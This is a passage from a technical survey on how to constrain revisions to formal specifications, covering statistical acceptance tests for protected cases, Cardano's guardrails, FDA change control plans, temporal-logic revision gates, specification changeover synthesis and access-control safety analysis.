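A success rate over all cases can look good while the protected cases fail. Let *w* be the share of obligations that come from protected triggers, *p*_core their success rate and *p*_other the success rate of the rest. The overall rate is

*p* = *w* · *p*_core + (1 − *w*) · *p*_other

Suppose the unprotected cases always succeed, so that *p*_other = 1. The overall rate is then 1 − *w*(1 − *p*_core), and with enough evidence a test of the average accepts the revision if this is above λ. Rearranging gives

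*p*_core > 1 − (1 − λ)/*w*

With λ = 0.9, this is a weak requirement on the protected cases. If they make up half of all cases, they need to succeed only 80% of the time for the revision to pass the average test, and if they make up a fifth, only 50%. If they make up less than a tenth, the right-hand side is negative, so the revision passes even if every protected case fails.

Lanotte calls this masked core failure, and his example shows that watching the average more closely does not help. Protected cases make up 1% of all cases. In the first phase, 1% of cases fail, spread evenly. In the second, every protected case fails and every other case succeeds. The overall success rate is 99% in both phases, but the success rate for protected cases falls from 99% to zero.

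This can happen even when the proposer isn't hostile. A proposer that learns from overall success rates has no reason to prefer a revision that works for rare, difficult cases, which are often the cases that prompted the requirement.

### Testing the average and the core separately

The remedy is to require two passes, one on all the cases since the candidate's selection and one on the protected cases alone. For each group, the governor calculates a lower bound on the success rate. If *q* cases have finished and a fraction *p̂* of them succeeded, the bound is

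*L* = *p̂* − √( ln(π²*q*² / 6δ) / 2*q* )

where δ is the chance of error allotted to that group for this revision. The *q*² inside the logarithm pays for checking the result after every case. The candidate takes effect only if the bound for all cases reaches the candidate's own λ and the bound for the protected cases reaches a separate threshold. The designer sets that second threshold in advance, so a revision that lowers λ makes the overall test easier but leaves the protected test unchanged.

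Both tests share a single lifetime error budget, which the governor divides over successive revisions as described in the previous section. The two groups can overlap because the chances of error are added together. Lanotte proves that, whatever the proposer does, the total budget is an upper limit on the chance of ever activating a revision whose true average success probability, over the cases tested, was below the threshold on either test.

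### What the experiments found

The main experiments used a proposer trained on 4,000 synthetic tasks to predict how well a candidate would do overall. The proposer had no data on whether protected cases succeeded. In one setting, every protected response failed, every other response succeeded, and both thresholds were 90%. Lanotte ran the two rules on the same 200 simulated streams for each protected share.

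| Protected share | Average-only test accepted the revision | Joint test accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 3% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 5% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 7% | 167 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The 33 exceptions at 7% were runs that ended before the average test had enough evidence. These results follow almost directly from the equation, because Lanotte built the streams to have the flaw. They confirm that the program works as intended but do not show how often real revisions behave like this.

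A further experiment held the protected share at 20% and varied the protected success rate, with 100 runs at each value. The results show the drawback of the joint test as well as its benefit.

| Protected success rate | Average-only test accepted | Joint test accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 |
| 88% | 100 | 0 |
| 92% | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 |

The joint test did not accept the revision at 80% or 88%, which was correct. At 92%, the revision was good enough, but the test still hadn't accepted it after 150,000 events, because confirming a rate so close to the threshold takes a lot of evidence.

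Lanotte also simulated 100 histories of repeated revisions. Protected cases made up 30% of all cases, and their success rate fell from 99% to 97%, then 80%, then 55%. In 27 histories, the average-only rule activated at least one revision while the protected rate was below 90%. The joint rule never did so, and it made fewer revisions, 2.7 per history compared with 4.8. With only 100 histories, the true rate of such activations under the joint rule could still be a few per cent.

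In these histories, every revision the average-only rule activated had a true average above the threshold, so the rule made no errors by its own standard. The error budget therefore held as its theorem guarantees, but in 27 histories a revision took effect while protected cases were failing too often. The budget limits errors only about the quantity being tested, so the choice of that quantity matters as much as the size of the budget.

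The last experiment simulated 30,000 low-oxygen alerts, about a tenth of them critical. The proposer suggested lengthening the response window from 1–3 time units to 1–8. With the longer window, staff met the requirement for 95.3% of all alerts but only 60.8% of critical ones. The average-only rule accepted the change after 3,321 alerts, and the joint rule never did. The governor rejected another proposal, which removed the protected response, without needing any data. The governor took about three times as long to run as a simple monitor, but still less than a millionth of a second per event.

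### The price of protecting rare cases

The joint test needs many protected cases, and these may be rare. Suppose the protected threshold is 90% and the test may err with probability 1.25%, half of the 2.5% allowed for one revision. Even if every protected case succeeds, the lower bound doesn't reach 90% until there are 928 of them. If protected cases are 1% of the total, the governor needs about 92,800 total cases. A ward with ten alerts a day would take about 25 years to collect that many.

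Later revisions cost more. If the allowance halves each time, the tenth needs about 1,270 flawless protected cases.

Lanotte's bound requires this many cases partly because it does not assume that cases are independent or that the success rate stays constant. In the first experiment, with a true success rate of 98%, it needed a median of 1,461 cases, whereas an exact test that assumes independence needed 240. With the exact test, about 140 flawless protected cases would be enough instead of 928, or 14,000 cases in all if 1% of cases are protected. However, alerts from the same patient or the same night shift are unlikely to be independent.

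Designers can also get results sooner by enlarging the protected group, but this makes the group's average easier to satisfy without helping the rare cases. Lanotte advises against adjusting the group for speed and says the safety requirement should define it.

### What the certificate leaves open

All the data are synthetic, including the alerts, whose success rates Lanotte chose to resemble a clinical workflow. Nobody has yet reported using the framework on a live specification.

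The guarantee covers only the cases tested before the revision took effect. Two processes can be identical until activation and differ afterward, and no test on past cases can tell them apart. Extending the guarantee to later cases requires assuming that conditions stay stable. That assumption is hard to justify for a method that starts only when conditions seem to have changed, and harder still if activating a revision changes the system's behavior.

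Each version also allows only one attempt to replace it. If the selected candidate never gathers enough evidence, the current version stays in force indefinitely and the governor considers no others. A poor or hostile proposer could freeze the specification by offering only candidates that will never pass. Lanotte notes that repeated attempts are possible if the error budget allows for them in advance.

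A less obvious limit is that the test measures whether the system meets the new requirement, not whether that requirement is safe. Suppose care on the ward gets worse, and staff who used to reach critical patients within 3 time units now take up to 8. If they reach patients within 8 units 97% of the time, a revision to an 8-unit window can pass both tests. Whoever put that window in the envelope was responsible for judging whether 8 units is soon enough for the patients.

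The mixture equation also applies inside the protected group. With a 90% threshold, one type of critical alert that makes up less than a tenth of all critical alerts could fail every time without lowering the protected average below the threshold. Testing more groups separately would help, but each extra group uses part of the error budget and has fewer cases to test.

### Cardano's guardrails script

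Envelopes already limit revisions in a working system outside AI. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) describes the governance of Cardano, a blockchain whose users have been able to vote on its rules since September 2024. An appendix to Cardano's constitution sets guardrails for the blockchain's adjustable settings. A program on the blockchain, the guardrails script, enforces some of them before any vote by rejecting proposals that break them.

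Many of the enforced guardrails limit a setting to a range. The maximum size of a block, the unit in which the blockchain records transactions, must stay between 24,576 and 122,880 bytes, and the treasury's share of newly released currency must stay between 10% and 30%. The script also rejects changes to any setting the appendix doesn't list. According to the *Technical Rationale for Guardrails* from Intersect, the organisation that looks after these settings, this ensures that nobody overlooks a setting when writing the guardrails.

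The constitution applies Lanotte's rule about open obligations to proposals, so the guardrails in force when someone submits a proposal continue to govern it even if they are later amended. The constitution also requires participants to monitor changes to network settings for at least ten days after they take effect, and to reverse them if too many blocks spread too slowly. Lanotte's certificate doesn't cover this follow-up.

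The script checks the proposed values alone, with no access to the current settings or the record of past changes. The constitution marks the rules that it cannot enforce for this reason:

- Nobody may change the treasury's share more than once in about six months. Checking this would require the change history.
- Nobody may reduce the maximum transaction size. Checking this would require the current value.
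- A block must be large enough to hold at least one transaction. The script permits any block limit down to 24,576 bytes and any transaction limit up to 32,768, so two settings that are each in range can break this rule together.

Limits on the pace of change are mostly advisory. The constitution recommends that the rate at which Cardano pays out its currency reserves should not vary by more than 10% in about a year. The script allows any rate from 0.1% to 0.5% per five-day period, so a single vote could move the rate from one end of that range to the other, a change that would take about 17 years at the recommended pace. Voters and a constitutional committee have to block excessive changes that the script allows.

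Nothing in Cardano's scheme is a core in Lanotte's sense, because the community can amend the constitution and replace the script. This takes at least 65% of the active voting stake. Intersect's *Updated Cardano Constitution* reports that an amended version passed with 79% and took effect in January 2026. A new script must be consistent with the constitution, but people have to judge whether it is. If the script and the written guardrails conflict, the script prevails until someone replaces it, so a programming mistake can become the rule.

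The threshold for adopting a new constitution must itself stay between 65% and 90%. An ordinary change of settings can't lower it below 65%, which limits the manoeuvre in Artikis's example run of lowering a threshold to make a later amendment easier. A new constitution could widen that range, but only after winning a vote under the old one.

### Change control plans for medical AI

The FDA has adopted a different kind of envelope for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to be reviewed along with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each.

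The plan's three parts describe the planned modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. In a summary of a parallel draft for all medical devices, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) notes that manufacturers should list each modification individually and set its acceptance criteria in advance. The envelope is therefore a list of approved changes rather than a range of values.

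This avoids two weaknesses of the 510(k) chains behind the hip implant. According to Greenlight Guru, which makes software for device companies, the assessment should compare each modified version of the device with the unmodified one, so the baseline stays fixed. It should also describe how the modifications affect one another and what their combined effect is.

However, this assessment of the combined effect is a prediction made before any of the modifications exist, and the FDA does not have to approve the results of each update before it reaches patients. The manufacturer proposes the changes, tests them and decides whether they meet the criteria, whereas Lanotte's governor keeps the proposer out of the decision.

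A plan's criteria determine whether it would detect a masked failure. The FDA's December 2024 text, in a copy published by the consultancy Innolitics, calls for continued safety and effectiveness "across the intended use populations". A manufacturer could meet this aim by setting a separate threshold for each group of patients. If it tested only overall accuracy, it could miss an update that improved the average but performed worse for a small group. A plan can also include a lifetime error budget, but that isn't one of its three parts.

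### The five proposals inside an envelope

Suppose the water plant's designers protect the requirement that the pump shuts down after every alarm. They also set an envelope that caps the concentration limit at 4.1 mg/L and the shutdown time at 10 seconds.

| Proposal | Check against the envelope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the limit to 4.1 | 4.1 is the highest value allowed | Permitted |
| 2. Shutdown in 8 s, not 10 s | 8 is below the highest value allowed | Permitted |
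| 3. Raise the limit to 4.2 | Above 4.1 | Refused |
| 4. "Alarm" means two sensors | No change to the core or the numbers | Permitted |
| 5. Raise the limit to 4.2 | Above 4.1 | Refused |

The final version has a limit of 4.1 mg/L and an 8-second deadline. The operators could later restore the 10-second deadline if a new pump needed it, which the tightening-only rule would not allow. With Lanotte's statistical test, the plant would keep the 10-second deadline while it gathered evidence from new alarms that the pump could stop within 8 seconds.

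The designers could also link the two numbers, allowing a limit of 4.1 only if the deadline is 8 seconds or less. The first proposal would then fail because the deadline is still 10 seconds, and the limit would stay at 4.0. The third proposal, another rise of 0.1 mg/L, would bring the limit to 4.1 instead of 4.2, and it would succeed because the deadline is 8 seconds by then. Any later attempt to restore the 10-second deadline would fail while the limit stayed at 4.1.

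The redefinition of "alarm" passes because the protected requirement still contains the same word. Cardano's rule against changing anything unlisted would stop it only if the definition counted as a setting, but here it belongs to the world model. The separate test on protected cases wouldn't catch it either, because runs in which only one sensor trips no longer create obligations and so drop out of the sample. The measured success rate can then go up.

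## Rules in temporal logic over the history of versions

The limits described so far compare a proposed version with the version in force, with the baseline, or with a fixed core and envelope. Other sensible limits depend on earlier revisions and events. The operators of the water plant might accept an occasional rise in the chlorine limit but not two in quick succession, or might forbid any loosening after an accident until someone has reviewed the whole specification. A program can apply such a rule only if it keeps some record of past revisions.

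Temporal logic can express these rules. A temporal formula usually describes the sequence of states in one run of a system, but it can also describe the sequence of versions of a specification, starting from the baseline, with each version treated as a state. Such a formula can serve as a meta-specification. Software engineers have used temporal logic in a similar way for system components. *Synchronous Control of Reconfiguration in Fractal Component-based Systems* (2011) mentions earlier work that used it to state how components may change while a system runs, so that a tool could check or monitor the changes.

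### Operators that look back

A gate that checks revisions has access to past versions but not future ones, so the most useful operators refer to the past. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) describes a set of these operators for finding errors in NASA software.

| Formula | When it is true at a given version |
|---|---|
| previously P | P was true at the version before |
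| once P | P is true now or was true at some earlier version |
| [P, Q) | P was true at some version, and Q has been false from that version until now |
| always P | P is true at every version in the sequence |
| eventually P | P is true now or will be true at some later version |

The baseline has no version before it. Havelund and Roşu treat the first state as if it had always held, so "previously P" has the same value as P in that state.

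With these operators, four possible rules are:

- **Tightening only.** For every behaviour *b*: always (allows *b* ⇒ previously allows *b*). The new version implies the old one, as in the rule that forbids all loosening.
- **Permanent bans.** For every action *a* on a list: always (allows *a* ⇒ not once forbids *a*). After any version has forbidden an action, every later version must forbid it too.
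- **Spacing.** always (raise ⇒ not previously raise, and not previously previously raise). "Raise" means that a version has a higher limit than the one before. No raise may come within two revisions of another.
- **Review after incidents.** always (loosening ⇒ [review, incident)). Here "review" and "incident" record what happened since the last version. A loosening requires a past review with no incident since.

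If the list of permanent bans included every behaviour, that rule would be the same as allowing only tightening, because a chain of tightenings never restores a forbidden behaviour. With a shorter list, the protected core can grow with experience while the rest of the specification can still be loosened. For example, if hand dosing is on the list and a revision forbids it after an accident, no later version can allow it again, even though the baseline allowed it and the designers never put the ban in the core.

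Such bans would be useful where software repairs specifications automatically. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) studies how to revise a specification after the system meets behaviour that the old version did not cover. The revision must allow that behaviour and leave a specification that some controller can satisfy. The paper notes that replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets these conditions, so it looks for revisions that preserve as much of the original intent as possible. A permanent ban would make part of that preference a requirement.

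### What two versions cannot show

The spacing rule shows why a history adds something to a comparison of versions. Consider two histories of the water plant, both starting from the baseline:

- In history A, the operators raise the limit to 4.1 mg/L and then cut the shutdown time to 8 seconds.
- In history B, they raise the limit to 4.1 mg/L, cut the shutdown time to 9 seconds and then cut it to 8.

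Histories A and B end at the same version, and in both someone now proposes a limit of 4.2. The spacing rule forbids the proposal in history A, where the last raise was two revisions ago, and permits it in history B, where the last raise was three revisions ago. The baseline, the current version and the proposal are the same in both histories, so no rule that depends only on those three documents could produce different results.

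In the same example, splitting the shorter deadline into two steps made the next raise possible sooner, and a proposer could exploit this with trivial edits. Measuring the gap in days rather than revisions prevents that. Havelund and Roşu's logic has no clock, and they list real time as a possible extension, but a program only has to store the date of the last raise to check this rule.

### Checking a rule with a few stored bits

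A gate could keep every old version and reread the whole list for each proposal. Havelund and Roşu's method avoids this. Each backward-looking operator depends only on the present and on one value from the step before:

- "Once P" is true if P is true now, or if "once P" was true at the step before.
- "[P, Q)" is true if Q is false now and either P is true now or "[P, Q)" was true at the step before.

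Their program takes a formula and generates a monitor for it, which works as follows:

1. It splits the formula into its parts, from the whole formula down to basic statements such as "raise".
2. It keeps two rows of bits, with one bit per part in each row. One row holds the values at the previous state and the other holds the values at the current state.
3. When a new state arrives, it evaluates the basic statements, then works upwards to the larger parts, using the previous row wherever an operator looks back.
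4. If the bit for the whole formula is 0, it reports a violation.
5. It copies the current row over the previous one and waits for the next state.

Havelund and Roşu's example formula requires that whenever *p* becomes true, *q* has been true at some point, and "*r* or *s*" has not stopped being true since. This formula has nine parts, so the monitor stores 18 bits. They note that only the operators that refer to earlier states need a stored value, which reduces the memory to three bits. The time to process each state depends on the length of the formula, not the length of the history.

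Their monitor reports a violation after it has happened. The only change needed to make it a gate for revisions is to run steps 3 and 4 on the proposed version before it takes effect. If the result is 0, the gate refuses the proposal and leaves the stored bits unchanged. If the result is 1, the version takes effect and the gate updates the bits.

This enforces any rule of the form "always P", where P depends only on the current and earlier versions. The baseline satisfies P, every version that the gate accepts satisfies P, and a refusal adds nothing to the sequence, so the whole history satisfies the rule, whoever writes the proposals. Havelund and Roşu accepted that watching one run of a program cannot prove the program correct, because other runs might fail. A specification has only one history, so this limitation matters much less here.

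Most of the computing goes into evaluating the basic statements. Checking for a "raise" in a numerical limit means comparing two numbers, but checking for a "loosening" requires a solver to compare two whole formulas. The gate also has to keep the full text of the current version for the solver's comparison.

The stored bits are enough only for the rule they were designed for. If the operators later want a gap of five revisions between raises instead of two, the gate has no record of what happened four or five revisions ago. It can recover the missing bits by replaying old versions, if someone kept them. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) is about changing the policy that a monitor checks.

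### The five proposals under the spacing rule

The spacing rule depends on the last two revisions, so the gate stores two bits to record whether each was a raise.

| Proposal | Raise? | Raise one revision ago? | Raise two revisions ago? | Result | Limit (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit up by 0.1 | Yes | No | No | Permitted | 4.1 |
| 2. Shutdown in 8 s | No | Yes | No | Permitted | 4.1 |
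| 3. Limit up by 0.1 | Yes | No | Yes | Refused | 4.1 |
| 4. "Alarm" means two sensors | No | No | Yes | Permitted | 4.1 |
| 5. Limit up by 0.1 | Yes | No | No | Permitted | 4.2 |

The gate refuses the third proposal because the first one raised the limit two revisions earlier. A refused proposal doesn't become a version, so the stored bits don't change. The new definition of "alarm" passes because it changes no numbers. The last two accepted revisions before the fifth proposal are therefore the shorter deadline and the new definition. Neither raised a limit, so the fifth proposal passes.

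The rule slows the rise but does not bound it. Doubling the original limit from 4.0 to 8.0 mg/L in raises of 0.1 mg/L takes at least 118 revisions instead of 40. The rule also does not limit the size of a raise, so it would allow the same increase in a single revision.

The same logic can bound the total if the formula counts raises instead of spacing them:

always not (raise and previously once (raise and previously once raise))

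The inner part is true at a second raise, so the formula forbids a third raise at any time. The gate needs at most four stored bits. If each raise may add no more than 0.1 mg/L, the limit can never exceed 4.2 mg/L. The gate would accept the first four of the five proposals and refuse the last, as the 5% cap did. Unlike that cap, the formula counts a raise that only reverses an earlier cut. Allowing more raises requires a longer formula, so an ordinary counter is more practical for large numbers of raises.

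### Why a promise to restore a limit needs a deadline

Operators often justify a loosening as temporary. Suppose they raise the chlorine limit while a filter is under repair and promise to restore it afterwards. If "relaxed" means that the limit is above 4.0 mg/L, the promise is

always (relaxed ⇒ eventually not relaxed)

No gate can enforce a promise to restore the limit eventually by refusing revisions. However many revisions leave the limit at 4.1, the operators could still restore it at the next one, so no finite history breaks the promise. The documentation for Spot, a software library for temporal logic, gives a similar example. A rule requires that, after somebody presses a button, a light stays red until it turns green. A light that stays red forever breaks this rule, but a monitor can never report the violation. The monitor that Spot builds therefore checks a weaker rule, under which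 the light may stay red forever.

A deadline turns the promise into a rule that a gate can check:

always not (relaxed and previously relaxed and previously previously relaxed)

The limit can now stay above 4.0 mg/L for at most two versions in a row. In the water plant, the gate accepts the first proposal and the shorter shutdown time. It rejects the other three proposals, including the new definition of "alarm", because each would create a third version in a row with the limit above 4.0. The next revision it accepts must bring the limit back to 4.0.

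However, refusing revisions can't make anyone propose one. If the operators are happy with the limit at 4.1 and need no other changes, they can stop proposing revisions, and the relaxed limit stays in force indefinitely. A deadline in calendar time has the same problem if missing it only causes the gate to refuse later proposals.

A more reliable approach is to put the expiry date into the relaxed version. For example, the specification could require a concentration of at most 4.1 mg/L until 1 March and at most 4.0 mg/L from then on. The old limit returns without a further decision, and the verifier will reject any controller that can't meet it by then. Postponing the date would loosen the specification, so the gate could detect the change and apply whatever rule it has for loosening.

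### The gap between two specifications

A formula over versions represents a revision as a single step from one state to the next, but in a real system the controller is partway through a task when the specification changes. The changeover may therefore be unsafe even if both versions are safe.

*Dynamic Reconfiguration of Business Processes* (Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, 2019) gives an example based on cancer treatment in Danish hospitals. Under the old rules, a doctor prescribes medicine and signs the prescription, and a nurse then either gives the medicine or records that they do not trust the prescription. A new rule forbids doctors from prescribing while new test results are waiting to be examined. The old workflow does not record whether results have arrived. If the hospital switches a patient directly to the new workflow, the software will run as if none had, and a doctor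 could prescribe without looking at results that have already arrived.

The safer course is to require someone to examine any results during the switch. Neither set of rules allows this, since the old one has no such step and the new one permits an examination only after the software has recorded the arrival of results. The researchers therefore add a transition requirement, a formula about what may happen between the two specifications. It refers to the moment when the old requirements stop and the moment when the new ones start. The problem is to find a controller that meets four conditions:

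1. The old requirements hold until the "stop old" event.
2. The transition requirement holds throughout.
3. The new requirements hold from the "start new" event onwards.
4. After the changeover begins, both events eventually happen.

The method uses controller synthesis, in which a program builds a controller from the requirements instead of checking one that people wrote. The result is a single controller with three phases. The first copies the old workflow so that the new controller can take over from the old one in any state, which is necessary because doctors and nurses continue to act while the software prepares the switch. The second carries out the transition, and the third follows the new rules. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) presents the general technique, which aims to guarantee that the update is safe and that it eventually happens.

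For the hospital, the researchers tried four transition requirements:

| Transition requirement | Behaviour of the resulting controller | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | A nurse can give medicine without a signed prescription after the old rules stop and before the new ones start | 18,667 |
| No activity while neither set of rules applies | The switch happens as soon as the current state is consistent with the new rules | 9,817 |
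| Examine test results first | The examination is the only activity between the two sets of rules | 11,155 |
| As in the second row, but wait if a nurse has recorded distrust | The switch waits until a nurse gives the medicine | 15,094 |

In the first row, both sets of rules forbid giving medicine without a signature, and the controller meets all four conditions, but it can still give unsigned medicine during the gap when neither set is in force. In the water plant, a controller could likewise add any amount of chlorine after the old limit ends and before the new one takes effect. A transition requirement could prevent this by keeping the pump off during the gap.

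The tool found a controller for all ten changeovers the researchers tried, across four business processes, and the largest had 52,652 states. Some combinations have no solution. For example, if the new rules may start only for patients who have no prescription yet, no controller can switch a patient who already has one.

Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, apply the method to drones that receive a new mission in flight. In one example, a drone patrols the left side of an area while the right side is a no-fly zone, and the new mission swaps the two. The drone can't always follow one mission or the other, because it can't cross without breaking one of them. They instead allow a period in which neither mission applies, during which the drone must stay in the two bottom cells of the map.

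In another example, a new rule forbids carrying three packages at once. If the drone is about to collect a third, the controller delays the switch to the new rules until the drone has made its deliveries under the old ones.

The computing time depends on the kind of goal. If the requirements consist of prohibitions and goals such as "keep returning to A and B", the problem can be solved in time polynomial in its size. But that size grows quickly, because the model has to include every combination of states the system's parts can be in.

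### Carrying over unfinished obligations

With transition requirements, people must decide what happens to obligations still open when an update arrives. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) derives this from the old specification instead. Suppose a server must eventually answer every request, and an update arrives after a request but before the answer. The new implementation must still answer it, even if its own specification doesn't mention that request. Lanotte's rule determines which version applies to an open obligation, while live synthesis constructs a controller that will fulfil it.

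Formally, the inputs are the old specification φ, the new specification ψ and a record η of what the old system did up to the update. The task is to construct an implementation that satisfies ψ from the update onwards and also completes whatever φ had left open at the end of η. A separate monitor can work out these obligations while the old system runs:

1. It starts with φ.
2. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what remains to be done. For example, "*a* until *b*" remains as it is while only *a* is true, and becomes "true" when *b* happens.
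3. For each state it reaches, it replaces the "always" parts with "true", so that only the open promises remain.

When an update arrives, the synthesis program combines these promises with ψ and looks for an implementation that satisfies both. In a stricter version of the problem, a single implementation must be able to take over at any moment, whatever the old system has done.

Checking an existing implementation is PSPACE-complete in the size of the two specifications. Constructing one is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially. Ordinary synthesis from temporal logic is just as hard, so the handover does not put the problem in a harder class.

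In tests on 21 pairs of small specifications, 17 had an implementation that could take over at any moment. In the other four, an update was possible from only some of the monitor's states (three out of nine in one case). The failures that the researchers explain involved arbiters, programs that share a resource among several clients. The old arbiter still had to give a client a grant, but the new specification forbade any grant without a new request. The slowest synthesis took about 17 seconds, though most of these examples involved no more than four clients or locations.

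In a newer variant, *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026), goals keep arriving while an agent runs. The paper uses a temporal logic for finite runs, so the agent must eventually stop, and any goal it hasn't met by then has failed.

Neither approach limits drift. In live synthesis, the old specification's promises survive the update but its prohibitions do not. If the old version caps the concentration at 4.0 mg/L and the new one allows 4.3, an implementation that reaches 4.3 after the update is correct. Nahabedian and colleagues' conditions likewise enforce the old requirements only until the "stop old" event, so a series of safe changeovers can lead to requirements arbitrarily far from the original ones. Limiting drift still requires a separate rule for which revisions are allowed.

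Frequent revisions can also keep a system from fulfilling its promises. In Zudaire and colleagues' version of the problem, the new controller may by default abandon any delivery that the old mission left unfinished, because an operator sometimes needs to cancel one. If a new mission always arrives before the drone completes a delivery, the drone might never deliver anything, even though every changeover would be correct. A transition requirement can prevent this by making the drone finish its pending deliveries first. A spacing rule can also help if it leaves enough time between revisions for the system to do what it promised.

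## Computing in advance which versions the revision rules allow

A gate that checks proposals one at a time may have a flaw that nobody notices until a series of revisions has produced an unsafe version. Before the first revision, designers can check whether the rules allow any such series.

If a bad sequence of revisions exists, reviewers can read it step by step and change the rules while that is still easy. As with choosing an envelope, they can do this before anyone has a particular revision to argue for.

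Computer security researchers have studied the same question since the 1970s for access control on shared computers.

### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) presents the founding model. It represents a system's permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

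Only commands can change the matrix. A command first checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one example, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, which makes him their owner. A second command lets an owner share a file, and Sam uses it to let Joe execute Code and read Data.

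A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can leak it. Because owners can always share their own files, Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking safety, so that the result shows what the remaining subjects could do.

For specifications, the matrix corresponds to a version and the commands to the permitted revisions.

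### Why no program can always answer

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can answer the safety question for every system of this kind. They showed that a matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. A chain of subjects represents the tape, with one subject for each cell. Each subject owns the next.
2. A right that a subject has over itself stands for the symbol in its cell. Another right marks the machine's position and its current state.
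3. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command, which tests for the old marks, deletes them and enters the new ones.
4. When the machine moves past the end of the chain, a command creates another subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No program can predict whether every Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide safety for every matrix and set of commands. Writing a separate program for each set of commands doesn't help, because there is a single fixed set for which no program can decide safety for every starting matrix.

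The question becomes decidable under some restrictions:

- **One operation per command.** A program can then always decide, but few useful systems qualify, since creating a file and recording its owner already takes two operations.
- **No creation.** The number of possible matrices is then finite. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, like the tightening check in linear temporal logic.

Forbidding deletion is not enough. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides, the question remains undecidable in that case.

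Harrison and colleagues argued that in the simplest case, where each command performs a single operation, an analyst can ignore deletions because commands never test for the absence of a right. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the resulting estimate of the problem's difficulty and corrected the proof. Deletions can matter because deleting a right and then granting it again counts as a leak under Harrison and colleagues' 1976 definition.

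An analyst may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe, and Harrison and colleagues say that designers should look for restricted cases. A meta-specification's rules should therefore probably be simple enough to analyse. Rules that let revisions add new requirements and defined terms without limit may have the same problem as commands that create subjects without limit.

### Roles that may grow or shrink

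Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, found a more tractable form of the question. They study trust management, in which several parties each write part of an access policy and can delegate decisions to one another. The policy consists of statements about who belongs to which role, and the analyst makes two lists:

- growth-restricted roles, whose definitions nobody may add to;
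- shrink-restricted roles, whose definitions nobody may remove anything from.

Any other change may happen, in any order and any number of times. The analyst then asks whether something is possible (true in at least one reachable policy) or necessary (true in all of them).

In their example, a company's managers have access to a resource and may delegate that access to employees. The human resources department can add managers but not remove them, and it can add or remove programmers. Alice, a manager, has delegated access to Bob, a programmer. Eve is an outsider.

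| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could Eve ever get access? | Yes, because the company might hire her |
| Will Alice always have access? | Yes |
| Will access always be limited to Alice and Bob? | No |
| Will everyone with access always be an employee? | Yes |

The answer about Eve shows why the choice of question matters. The company can't list everyone who should never have access, and Li and colleagues consider the last question a more natural way to state the policy.

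A program can answer the first three questions without trying out sequences of changes. In this policy language, adding a statement never takes anyone out of a role. The program can therefore assume that every role that can grow already contains everybody, and work out who would have access. Anyone who lacks access even under that assumption can never get it. To find who will always have access, the program removes every statement that can be removed and checks who still has access. Both calculations take time that grows at most with the cube of the policy's size.

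The last question is harder, because a change can give someone access and another can make them an employee, so neither extreme policy settles it. Its difficulty depends on the language:

| What policy statements can express | Difficulty of comparing two roles in every reachable policy |
|---|---|
| Direct membership, and one role including another | Polynomial time |
| The same, plus "members of both roles" | coNP-complete |
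| The first row, plus delegation to everyone in a role | PSPACE-complete |
| All of these | At most exponential time on a machine that can guess; exact difficulty unknown |

Li and colleagues intend organisations to run the analysis before making a change. A security officer records the questions and their acceptable answers, and whoever controls a restricted role must rerun the analysis before editing that role. This procedure can enforce requirements that the policy language cannot express, such as a ban on anyone holding two particular roles at once.

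Li and colleagues also criticise the 1976 advice to delete trusted subjects. An untrusted subject may be able to use a command that refers to a trusted one, and deleting the trusted one hides that possibility. They instead keep every subject in the policy and restrict only what can change.

### Rules with conditions

In trust management, the two lists stay the same however the policy changes. But most revision rules depend on the current version, as does the one linking the chlorine limit to the shutdown deadline in one of the water plant's envelopes. Researchers have studied rules of this sort in role-based access control, where permissions belong to roles and administrators assign people to roles under conditions such as "must already be an employee" or "must not be a cashier".

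In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues warn that changes by different administrators can interact in unintended ways that are hard to see by inspection. They prove that deciding whether a person can ever reach a given role is PSPACE-complete, partly by connecting the problem to planning in AI, where a program searches for actions that lead to a goal, which in a safety analysis is an unwanted state.

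*Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) describes a bank that wants at least two administrators to take part whenever a cashier becomes a loan officer or the reverse. Suppose Carl is a cashier. Andy can remove him from that role, Alice can make him an employee, and Adam can then make him a loan officer. To test whether one administrator could make this change alone, the analyst marks the others as trusted, meaning that they take no action, and checks whether the change is still possible.

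Jha and colleagues also found that the problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete if administrators can never remove anyone from a role, because each person's history is then short. If no rule requires the absence of a role and no two roles exclude each other, a program can solve the problem in linear time. Conditions of the form "only if nobody has yet done X" are therefore hard to analyse, in revision rules too, although they are often the most natural to write.

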